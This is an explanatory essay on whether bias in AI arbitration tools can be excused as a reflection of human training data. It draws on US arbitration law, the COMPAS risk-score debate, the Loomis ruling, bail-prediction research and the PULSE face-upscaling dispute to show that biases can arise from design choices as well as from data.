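# AI bias in dispute resolution: whether it justifies rejecting the tool or only reflects human data

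## What the training-data argument says and what it must show

In arbitration, two parties agree to have a neutral person, the arbitrator, settle their dispute privately with a binding decision called an award. Arbitrators have begun to use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to sort evidence and draft awards. Researchers who test such models as judges find biases in them, meaning that facts which should not matter, such as a party's sex, change the result. According to the training-data argument, a common defence of these models, the biases come from human-made data and not from malice, so they are no reason to reject the tool.

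Suppose a homeowner withholds the last $40,000 of the price of a kitchen extension because the new roof leaks, and the contract sends the dispute to arbitration. Both sides upload their evidence, a model drafts an award ordering the homeowner to pay the builder $31,000, and an arbitrator reads and signs it. The builder has been in dozens of past arbitrations. Now suppose someone reruns the same file but presents the builder as a first-time party, and the new draft awards $22,000. Researchers call this a counterfactual test. One rerun proves little, because a model can give different answers to the same file. But if the gap persists across hundreds of reruns, the model favours repeat players, meaning parties who appear in arbitration often.

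The homeowner has few ways out. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 (FAA) governs most such cases. Typically, the parties first agree to arbitrate, often through a clause in a contract signed long before the dispute. They appoint an arbitrator, or a court does if they cannot agree. The arbitrator takes evidence, from witnesses at a hearing or, in smaller cases, from documents alone, and issues the award. If the loser does not pay, the winner asks a court to confirm the award, which makes it an enforceable judgment.

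Under section 10 of the Act, the loser can have a court set the award aside only for corruption, fraud or undue means, "evident partiality" in the arbitrator, misconduct such as refusing to hear material evidence, or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the parties gave. Evans (2026) notes in *The Silicon Arbiter* that the Supreme Court has held this list to be exclusive, so the parties cannot add grounds by contract. The list does not include misreading the contract or misjudging the roof. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, said in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and doubted that even an invented citation would be enough to undo an award.

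### How a model comes to lean

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They show it a passage, have it guess the next word, and adjust its internal numbers so that the correct word becomes slightly more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions the model has absorbed grammar, facts and a good deal of what its sources took for granted about people. Post-training comes next. Human raters or automated graders score the model's answers, and the developers adjust it towards the answers that score well. So the "human data" behind a model includes a company's own choices about what a good answer looks like, as well as the writing of strangers. (How much bias comes from data and how much from design is a technical dispute of its own.)

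Bias differs from noise. If a sound award in the kitchen case is $25,000 and the model's drafts scatter evenly between $22,000 and $28,000, the scatter is noise. If the drafts centre on $31,000 whenever the builder is a repeat player, the $6,000 gap is bias. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures the scatter. Averaging many drafts reduces the variance but doesn't change the bias.

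Human arbitrators show both noise and bias. Scherer and Hall (2021), in *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd*, describe an experiment by Haggard and Mentschikoff in which 20 panels of arbitrators heard the same dispute between a manufacturer and a broker. Half of the panels consisted of brokers and half of manufacturers. The broker panels were far more likely to find for the broker. This gap between the two trades was bias, although presumably none of the arbitrators thought of themselves as unfair. Disagreement among the broker panels would have been noise.

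### The argument, premise by premise

Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby!*, make the argument outright for arbitration. They hold that people's own behaviour, scraped from the internet, forms the training data, and ask: "Why should we reject a tool that merely reflects ourselves?" The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading US provider of arbitration services that sells an AI system for drafting construction awards, supplies a comparison with human deciders. Put together, and made as strong as it can be, the case runs like this:

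1. A model's biases reproduce patterns in data that people made.
2. The model has no malice and nothing to gain from either party.
3. The alternative is a human arbitrator, who has biases too, and whose mind nobody can audit or correct as testers can audit and correct a model.
4. People are entitled to choose by contract how to settle their own disputes.
5. Bias is a reason to reject a decision-maker only if it springs from malice or leaves the parties worse off than the available alternative would.

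Therefore a model's bias is no reason to reject it as arbitrator for parties who have agreed to it.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 come from Broyde and Mei. Many others share the first. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025), for example, predicts without qualification that algorithms will be biased for as long as people are. Premise 3 is the theme of the American Arbitration Association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future*, a December 2025 article on the views of the association's president, Bridget McCormack. She argues that people accept opaque decisions from judges and arbitrators every day, while developers can build an AI system to show how it reaches a decision. Premise 5 is a reconstruction. The conclusion doesn't follow without something like it, and Broyde and Mei assume it in their rhetorical question.

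Premise 1 explains why a model without malice could still be biased, and it makes it plausible that people have the same biases. It does not show that the biases are small or that anyone should put up with them. Broyde and Mei go further when they write that offensive output reflects the training data and is no sign of "inherent malice or error in the AI itself". Their point about malice is fair, but output that reflects the training data can still be an error, at least for an arbitrator. A draft that charges the homeowner $9,000 more because of the builder's past custom is wrong on the merits, regardless of where the model learned to do this.

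### From "no malice" to "fit to decide"

A biased AI tool can be unfit to decide disputes even though its bias involves no malice, just as a butcher may not use a scale that reads 200 grams heavy. Malice matters when deciding whether to condemn someone, but a tool's fitness to decide a dispute depends on whether the parties get a result that follows from their evidence and their contract.

A real case comes from St George's, a London medical school that used a computer program in the 1980s to screen applicants because it had more than it could interview. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, recounts that the program was trained on the school's own admission files from earlier years and reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*,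 an editorial in the British Medical Journal, judged that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system, almost the same phrase Broyde and Mei used 36 years later. They also reported that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Collier (2020), one of the two lecturers who reported the program, recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* that after an official inquiry the Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of systematic racial discrimination through the program's operation.

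Premises 1 and 2 were true of that program, but it was still unfit to choose doctors. A defender of AI arbitration could reasonably answer that the human selectors had been just as bad, so going back to them would not have helped the applicants. That answer relies on the comparison in premise 3, not on the absence of malice, so a careful defender would probably drop malice from premise 5.

At least four separate questions are in play, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

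The source of the bias matters mostly for how developers fix it, since the homeowner owes the same $31,000 either way. If the bias towards the builder comes from old awards, developers might filter or reweight them. If it comes from post-training, they would have to change how they score answers.

Nobody can sensibly blame the model, which leaves the people around it. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that behind every AI decision is an organisation that chose to use AI for the task. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) accepts that AI arbiters can be free of the personal biases that lead human deciders into corruption, but raises the question of who is accountable when their judgment is flawed. Evans sees an "accountability gap" here because the system cannot bear responsibility, its developers disclaim it, and the parties may not understand what they agreed to. Being unable to blame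 the model is part of this problem, since a human arbitrator at least signs the award and can lose their reputation over it.

Human deciders have a poor record. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists controlled experiments in which jurors or professional judges showed anchoring (being pulled towards a number they have just heard), hindsight bias, gender bias and bias against out-groups, among others. Scherer and Hall cite a study in which around 80 percent of arbitrators failed a short set of reasoning puzzles, and a survey in which nearly 88 percent said they sometimes form a preliminary view before the hearing. These findings establish that human bias exists, but they do not compare it with a model's, and *Man and machine* warns that the research falls far short of a direct estimate of human error. Testing premise 3 requires people and models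 to decide the same cases, with the same irrelevant facts varied.

McCormack's point about auditing is strong, since nobody can rerun a human arbitrator a thousand times with the builder's history removed. Cox (2026), writing in the Arizona State Law Journal, adds that human judges do not provide the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines, so the demand is not a reason to prefer humans. But whoever runs the system controls the auditing. The homeowner has one award, with reasons that may seem sound, and no access to the model. Unless the operator publishes its tests or lets the parties run their own, the possibility of testing does little to help the homeowner detect or contest bias.

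### Three things "reject" can mean

Broyde and Mei aim their argument at "outright rejection", and how well it works depends on what someone proposes to reject.

The broadest proposal would ban models from arbitration altogether, even for document searches. The training-data argument succeeds against a total ban, but such a ban was never very plausible, and few people in the field seem to want one. Evans, who opposes AI arbitrators under current law, cites a 2025 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case in which 91 percent of respondents expected to use AI for research and data analysis, and 77 percent thought it appropriate for arbitrators to use it to calculate damages.

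Evans favors a narrower proposal, which lets models assist but not decide. On this view, the arbitrator must have the evidence, expertise and authority to reject the draft, and must take personal responsibility for the award. An arbitrator who only scans the draft for obvious mistakes has delegated the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, makes this standard hard to meet in practice. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people may also follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. And a bias like the one in the kitchen case is nearly invisible in a single file. Each finding in the $31,000 draft might be defensible on its own, so even a conscientious arbitrator could sign it. Broyde and Mei think arbitration may not need supervision of the system at all, as long as both parties agreed to the method.

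That leaves a proposal to reject AI arbitrators only for people who did not freely agree to them, which depends on premise 4. Broyde and Mei question what right programmers and policymakers have to decide for the disputants. That is a good question when two construction companies both have lawyers, but a much weaker one when a homeowner has signed the builder's standard form. Evans suggests that if Congress ever authorises AI arbitration, it should require specific, informed agreement, which a standard-form clause would not satisfy, and might reserve employment discrimination and civil rights claims for human arbitrators. The American Arbitration Association uses its system only when both parties agree at the start of a dispute. It also expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment cases, according to Bloomberg Government, and the weaker party in those cases often has little say over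 the contract.

### Impartiality without malice

Courts can set aside an arbitration award without finding that the arbitrator had improper motives. In the US Supreme Court case *Commonwealth Coatings Corp. v. Continental Casualty Co.* (1968), a painting subcontractor had taken a payment dispute to arbitration. The prime contractor on the other side had paid the supposedly neutral third arbitrator, an engineering consultant, about $12,000 over four or five years, including for work on the projects in dispute. The subcontractor learned of this only after the award. It did not allege actual bias, and the Court saw no reason to suspect improper motives, but the Court still held that the award could not stand. The majority reasoned that arbitrators must disclose dealings that might create an impression of possible bias. It added that courts should, if anything, guard arbitrators' impartiality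 more carefully than that of judges, because arbitrators decide both law and facts without appeal.

Three justices dissented, arguing that "evident partiality" required conduct, or at least "an attitude or disposition", favouring one side. Even that narrower reading does not require malice, since a person can be disposed to favour old customers without wishing anyone harm. Lower courts have since disagreed about how much a challenger must prove. A petition that SCOTUSblog lists asked the Supreme Court to choose between requiring that the arbitrator "might reasonably be thought biased" and requiring that a reasonable person "would have to conclude" that the arbitrator was biased. These standards differ greatly, but neither requires ill will.

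English law reaches a similar position in a different way. In *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd* (2020), a UK Supreme Court case arising from the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster, Halliburton was in arbitration with its insurer, Chubb, when the presiding arbitrator accepted another appointment from Chubb in an overlapping case without telling Halliburton. The court asks whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias. It held that the arbitrator had breached a legal duty to disclose the appointment, but Halliburton lost because such an observer would not have inferred bias by the time of the hearing on removal, partly because the law on disclosure had been unclear and partly because Chubb was unlikely to gain anything. As Scherer and Hall explain, the judges accepted that unconscious bias can count but found it hard to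 prove or refute. They declined to "make windows into men's souls" and looked instead at how things appeared from outside.

Defenders of AI arbitration have a good reply. Both cases concerned a person's interests and ties, consulting fees in one and repeat appointments in the other, whereas a model has no clients or career. Evans develops this point in the first half of the article in The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law (2026), defining partiality as favouring a side because of relationships, interests or prejudices, and arguing that an algorithm is incapable of it. A party might therefore prove that a model's training data systematically disadvantage certain claimants and still fail to show evident partiality as courts have interpreted it. This seems right as a reading of the FAA, or at least likely to persuade a court that sticks closely to the text.

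This reply is awkward for the defenders, however. Judges look at fees and appointments because they cannot observe an arbitrator's leanings directly, and such ties are the best outward sign of them. Testers can measure a model's leanings directly, so its lack of ties is much less reassuring. The remedy for a tie is early disclosure, which lets the parties accept or refuse the arbitrator. A comment in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Revised Uniform Arbitration Act* supports settling such questions early because courts face legal and practical limits in policing partiality once an award exists. The natural counterpart for a model would be to show both parties its results on counterfactual tests before they agree to use it, though neither Supreme Court was considering this.

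Evans also does not treat the reply as a point in the model's favour. The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law article uses the term "vacatur gap" for error and bias that section 10 does not cover (vacatur is the American term for setting an award aside). Evans concludes that courts should not confirm awards made by a model alone, and that any statute permitting such awards should add systematic bias as a ground for review. Under present law, the homeowner could have the award set aside if the arbitrator had not disclosed once earning $12,000 from the builder. But on Evans's reading, a model's bias of $9,000 towards the builder would not count as evident partiality, even if the homeowner proved it.

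## COMPAS risk scores in American criminal courts

American criminal courts debated much of this question a decade before arbitrators did, over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments place offenders and plan their treatment. Courts then began using the scores for bail and sentencing, and in 2016 the scores led to the first large public dispute over inherited bias in a tool that judges consult.

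Staff fill in a questionnaire using the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for general reoffending and one for violent reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The questionnaire has 137 items, but most measure needs and are not used in the risk score, according to the *Official Response to Science Advances* by equivant (formerly Northpointe). The scores that matter to a judge depend largely on criminal history.

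The program at St George's learned from the selectors' own decisions, so it picked up their prejudices directly. COMPAS predicts what a defendant will do later, which Northpointe's guide defines as a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. Nobody has a complete list of those offenses. Researchers have arrests and charges, which depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on what people do. Police decisions therefore affect the records, even though predicting behavior seems safer than predicting an official's opinion of the defendant.

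*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Some people recorded as not reoffending therefore probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, checking the tool's fairness against these records can give misleading results.

If 40 percent of the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in the first and only half in the second, the records will show reoffending rates of 30 and 20 percent. A tool fitted to those records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as one and a half times as risky as people from the second. Its predictions will appear accurate when compared with later arrests, because the same policing produced those arrests and the original records.

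### ProPublica and Northpointe

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation called "Machine Bias". One of its examples compared a young black woman who received a high score but had faced no new charges since with a white man who received a low score but was by then serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the journalists also analysed the scores statistically. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, also published by ProPublica, describes their method.

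ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. It kept the 11,757 people the county had scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. To compare errors, it used 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

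COMPAS had flagged as risky 805 (45 percent) of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest and 349 (23 percent) of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest. These percentages are its false positive rates. Among defendants who did reoffend, COMPAS had given a low score to 28 percent of the black defendants and 48 percent of the white ones. Even after adjusting for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, ProPublica found black defendants 45 percent more likely to get a higher score.

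Northpointe replied that flagged defendants of both races were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica's own counts support this: 63 percent of the flagged black defendants and 59 percent of the flagged white defendants had a new arrest. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized the investigation, found that each score corresponded to a similar likelihood of reoffending for both races, which statisticians call calibration.

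The two sides were dividing by different totals. ProPublica calculated what share of the people who didn't reoffend had been flagged by COMPAS, while Northpointe calculated what share of the flagged people did reoffend. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend has good reason to care about ProPublica's number, while a judge looking at a score of 8 will probably care more about Northpointe's.

Some critics thought ProPublica set the bar too low by counting medium scores as flags, but Chouldechova found that a large gap in error rates remained at a stricter cut-off. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the dataset mistakenly contained too many reoffenders, which gave an overall reoffending rate of 45.1 percent instead of 36.2 percent. Correcting this lowers the share of flagged people who reoffended but barely changes the false positive rate, which is calculated only from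 people who did not reoffend.

### Why both sides were right

Chouldechova showed that the two findings fit together, and that one more or less guarantees the other. Four quantities are involved, each measured within a single group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
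- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

For any group and any tool that flags people,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The formula follows from counting the people in each category. If 500 of 1,000 people reoffend, a tool with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60 percent and a false negative rate (FNR) of 40 percent misses 200 of the reoffenders and flags the other 300. Those 300 make up 60 percent of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in all, 200 of whom do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 200 out of 500 non-reoffenders, or 40 percent.

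In a second hypothetical group of 1,000, only 30 percent reoffend, and the PPV and FNR are the same. The tool flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders. Since 60 percent of its flags are correct, it flags 300 people in total, including 120 of the 700 non-reoffenders, for a false positive rate of 17 percent. A non-reoffender in the first group is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, although the tool finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags are equally reliable.

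In the Broward data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were arrested again. With ProPublica's counts in the formula, this difference in base rates alone accounts for roughly 15 to 17 of the 21 percentage points between the two false positive rates, depending on which group's positive predictive value and false negative rate are held fixed. The rest comes mainly from COMPAS flagging a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

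Unless the base rates become equal or the tool raises no false alarms, better engineering can't remove this conflict, and someone has to choose which measure to give up. In the example, lowering the first group's false positive rate to 17 percent at the same PPV would mean missing about 74 percent of its reoffenders instead of 40 percent. Chouldechova found a similar result in Broward County, where matching the white false positive rate this way would mean missing around 70 percent of black reoffenders. The alternative is to let PPV differ, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each race. Chouldechova thinks this may be preferable in some cases, though two people with the same score could then be treated differently because of their race.

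Unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal sentences for people who do not reoffend. Chouldechova considers a simple policy where defendants flagged as high risk get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. The average gap between black and white non-reoffenders is then the difference between the two penalties times the difference in false positive rates. At ProPublica's rates, if a flag added twelve months to a sentence, black non-reoffenders would serve about two and a half months more on average than white non-reoffenders.

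Defenders of COMPAS can fairly point out that this gap requires no prejudice in the software or at Northpointe, and that it would appear even if the data recorded every crime perfectly. But saying that the tool only reflects the data doesn't settle who should bear the harm, and Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Northpointe's defence relies on equal PPVs in arrest data, which show that a flag predicts arrest about equally well for both races. That is reassuring only if arrests track crime equally well for both. Design choices also mattered, not just data, such as the decision about where "low" ends.

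### A defendant's challenge in Wisconsin

In July 2016, less than two months after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on a defendant's objection to COMPAS in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped more serious charges over a drive-by shooting, in which Loomis denied taking part, but the plea deal let the judge consider them.

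COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales. The judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and "the risk assessment tools" when ruling out probation. The sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, for three reasons. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so a defendant could not check it. The score described a group rather than an individual. It also took sex into account.

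The court answered the secrecy objection by saying that Loomis could verify the 21 questions and answers about criminal history in the COMPAS report, and could argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong. That is true, but it gives a defendant little help. Someone who confirms that the file correctly lists twelve arrests still can't tell how much those arrests raised the score, or whether they should have.

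The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department says that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court's solution was to let judges treat the score as one piece of information among several.

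The justices reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. A man and a woman with otherwise identical files might therefore get different scores. Counterfactual tests are designed to detect this difference, but the court counted it as a gain in accuracy. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, which might have had a different outcome. The court's reasoning has some force for forecasts, where sex carries statistical information, but none for questions of fact, such as whether a roof leaks.

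The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, with limits. They may use a score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to set the terms of supervision, and as one factor in deciding whether someone can live safely in the community. They may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

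Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings. These tell the judge that:

- Northpointe keeps the weighting of factors secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
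- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it. This distinction is hard to enforce. The sentencing judge in this case cited the score as a reason for ruling out probation, then said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. That may be true, but a defendant has almost no way to prove otherwise once the judge has listed other reasons. The same problem arises in arbitration when a person reviews a machine's output.

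It is unclear whether the warnings have changed any decisions. The court predicted that they would help judges weigh the scores properly, but it gave no evidence, and nobody seems to have published a direct test of the Wisconsin warnings since. Loomis's own case is mildly discouraging, because the report on him already carried the corrections department's notice that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence, and the judge mentioned them.

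The warnings are also hard to act on. A judge who reads that some studies have raised questions about minority offenders' scores doesn't learn whether to treat a black defendant's score of 8 as an 8, a 7 or a 5. Justice Abrahamson, who joined the majority opinion, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The court had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining COMPAS, and she acknowledged that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it works and got few answers.

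### Mayson's mirror

Sandra Mayson, then a law professor at the University of Georgia, thought both sides of the COMPAS dispute had missed the larger problem. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), she argues that all prediction assumes the future will resemble the past. If police arrested black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast will show them being arrested more often in the future, whether a judge or a computer makes it.

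Mayson therefore rejects the three usual remedies. Removing inputs that correlate with race either leaves the disparity in place or makes the tool less accurate. Adjusting the outputs until they are equal across races makes the forecast fit an assumption that nobody can verify, because the real rates of offending are unknown. Going back to judges' intuition would "discard the precise mirror for the cloudy one", because judges also draw on an unequal past but leave no formula that anyone can inspect.

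This is probably the best version of premise 3, that the human alternative is no better. It also resembles Broyde and Mei's question about rejecting a tool that merely reflects ourselves. But Mayson draws a very different conclusion from the same image. If no data fairly represent who commits serious crime, she argues, then nobody has a sound basis for predicting it, and the state should not lock people up based on such a prediction, whether it comes from software or a judge. She also argues that officials should not predict "any arrest" instead just because arrests are easier to count. Where the data are fair, she wants the state to respond to high risk with support wherever possible, and thinks algorithms could help find the people who need it. On this view, if humans share the bias, that is a reason to limit what they may do with their own predictions too.

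Applying the argument to arbitration requires care. Mayson writes that there is "every reason to expect" as much racial inequality from human prediction as from algorithms, but this is an expectation, not a measurement. Judges might add their own prejudices to the pattern in the records, or they might correct for it by discounting a string of petty arrests from a heavily policed street.

Mayson's argument is also about predicting events that have not happened yet, where mirroring past data is unavoidable. The arbitrator in the kitchen dispute has to establish what the contract required and what the builder did, using photographs, invoices and witnesses, rather than forecast how the builder will behave. Bias towards repeat players is therefore much harder to excuse in a model used for a dispute about finished work, such as a roof.

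### Judges against an algorithm on bail

The best-known comparison of algorithms with human judges concerns bail. Millions of times a year, American judges decide whether to jail or release someone awaiting trial, and the decision depends on a guess about what the person would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used past cases to simulate what would have happened if an algorithm had made those guesses.

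In one simulation, the algorithm jailed as many people as the judges did but chose them differently, and crime fell by up to 24.7 percent. Alternatively, it could cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. The reduction in disparities matters most to defenders of AI decision-makers, because it suggests that a tool that learned from an unequal system could still produce less unequal results than its judges, at least in simulation.

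The weak point in comparing the algorithm with judges is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. If the algorithm would release someone whom a judge jailed, the data contain no outcome to check that choice against. The judge may have jailed that person because of something the file left out, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Assuming that the person would have behaved like released defendants with similar files would then make the algorithm's choice look safer than it was.

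Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using courts' near-random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose one judge jails 20 percent of defendants and a stricter one jails 40 percent. If courts assign cases at random, the two caseloads should be alike. Researchers can take the defendants the lenient judge released, whose later conduct they can see, and have the algorithm choose the riskiest of them to jail until 40 percent of that judge's caseload is jailed. They can then compare crime among those who remain free with crime among the defendants the strict judge released.

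This clever solution makes the study much stronger than a plain comparison of predictions. But it provides no information about people whom even the most lenient judges jail, so a simulation that releases many of them has to rely on assumptions. The figures also come from a simulation, not a courtroom where judges could ignore the algorithm. Finally, judges may have aims beyond the outcome that the algorithm predicts, such as racial equity or preventing violent crime more than crime in general, and the researchers had to allow for this.

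Missing outcomes remain a problem in recent work. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, published in July 2026, uses a model to estimate the risk that someone the police have stopped is carrying a weapon. The model's predictions were well calibrated across groups, as those of COMPAS roughly were, but it could learn only from stops in which officers had chosen to frisk the person.

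The bail result also doesn't automatically apply to the products that courts buy. *Psychological AI* reports that American courts have consulted COMPAS for more than a million defendants, and that it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. equivant disputed a 2018 article along these lines, saying it misdescribed the risk model and lacked an external validation sample. In the Loomis case, Justice Abrahamson cited a study in which gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. Kleinberg and colleagues had tested their algorithm against the judges it would replace or advise. Wisconsin, however, chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012 and still had not finished checking whether it worked on people in Wisconsin in 2016, when the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved its use in sentencing.

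## The 2020 dispute over whether bias is only a data problem

ProPublica and Northpointe had disagreed about how to measure bias. In June 2020, after an image tool turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man, AI researchers argued publicly about what causes it. Their dispute bears on premise 1 of the training-data argument, that a model's biases reproduce patterns in data that people made.

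The tool, PULSE, came from Duke University. Menon, Damian and colleagues explain in *PULSE* (2020) that nobody can recover the original from a very blurred face, because many different sharp faces shrink to the same few pixels. PULSE instead searches the faces that Nvidia's StyleGAN generator can produce for a realistic one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk. Any such face counts as a success, whether or not it resembles the person. According to VentureBeat, PULSE also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair.

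A psychologist tweeted that the Obama picture showed the dangers of bias in AI. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, replied, "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He said StyleGAN had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, objected, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) also quotes a talk in which Gebru complained that many people's understanding went no further than diversifying datasets, while social and structural problems were ignored.

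LeCun and Gebru were partly arguing about different things. LeCun was explaining one model's output, and Gebru was objecting to a general habit of explaining harm as a data problem. LeCun soon said as much, and listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features (the inputs that designers select), the model's architecture, its training objective, and how people deploy it. But according to The Gradient, an online magazine, he still held that data was the primary source of bias in modern systems, because they learn their own features from raw inputs. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, replied that this framing moves responsibility away from the designer.

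The argument then turned to how LeCun had spoken to Gebru. Critics accused him of lecturing a Black woman on her own field and telling her to be less emotional, while supporters saw a good-faith attempt at debate. LeCun apologised for how he had communicated, Gebru found the apology inadequate, and he left Twitter at the end of the month.

LeCun was probably right about PULSE specifically. The Duke team first looked for faults in its own search method. It widened and narrowed the region of StyleGAN's outputs that PULSE searched, and restarted the search from many random points in case it was missing faces of colour, but neither change seemed to matter. The team also measured how often PULSE found any match, using 100 faces per group. The rate was 79 percent for Black faces, 83 for white faces and 90 for Latino faces, so trouble finding a match could not be the main explanation. The remaining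 explanation was StyleGAN itself, whose faces were 72.6 percent white and 10.1 percent Black in an analysis the team cites.

The team did not retrain StyleGAN on other faces, which would have tested the Senegal claim directly. It also noted that generators of this type may fail to cover the full range of their training data, which can make an imbalance worse. Imbalanced training data also doesn't explain why the problem went unnoticed. Such tools are usually tested on a set of celebrity photographs, almost 90 percent of them of white people, and PULSE had a failure rate of zero on it. Researchers chose that test, so their decisions contributed to the oversight even if nobody had bad intentions.

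### From the data to the finished model

A year later Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google, described the belief that a model "merely reflects" the bias in its dataset as "surprisingly sticky". Her paper *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021) argued that design choices also contribute to harm. Several experiments can be used to check this claim because they measure what happens between the data and the finished model.

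Even a dataset that includes everyone needs a recorded right answer for each example, and that record can be a poor substitute for the truth. In the COMPAS data, for example, arrests stand in for crimes. *No-boundary thinking*, an article on AI in medicine, cites work by Obermeyer and colleagues for the point that a seemingly effective stand-in for the truth can be the source of bias. In arbitration, the obvious stand-ins are past awards, which record what an arbitrator decided, not necessarily what the contract required.

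Developers choose what training rewards, which is often average accuracy. For *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained a program to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. It was right 94.7 percent of the time, but missed 63 percent of the blond men and only 19 percent of the blond women. Blond women made up 14 percent of the training images and blond men 0.85 percent. On similar images, a program that never labelled a man blond would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy, so training for average accuracy does little to teach it to recognize blond men.

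A simple audit could easily miss this. The program's overall error rate was 2.4 percent for men and 7.2 percent for women, so anyone comparing accuracy by sex would have concluded that it worked better for men. During the PULSE dispute, LeCun recommended showing a network each category equally often during training. That might well help blond men, but another researcher pointed out at the time that it is also a choice about the algorithm.

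Training can also exaggerate a pattern in the data. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied a model that labels what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it. Men were the cooks in 33 percent of the training images of cooking, but the model labeled the cook as a man in only 16 percent of new cooking images. A model that only reflected its data would have stayed near 33 percent.

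A short calculation suggests why this happens. Suppose the model can't make out the cook's sex in a particular photograph. If it guesses in proportion to the training data, saying "woman" 67 percent of the time, it will be right in

$$0.67^2 + 0.33^2 \approx 0.56$$

or 56 percent of such cases. If it always says "woman", it will be right in 67 percent of them. Training for accuracy therefore favours turning a tendency into a rule. Zhao and colleagues describe this effect in simpler classifiers, and more complicated models can show a milder version of it.

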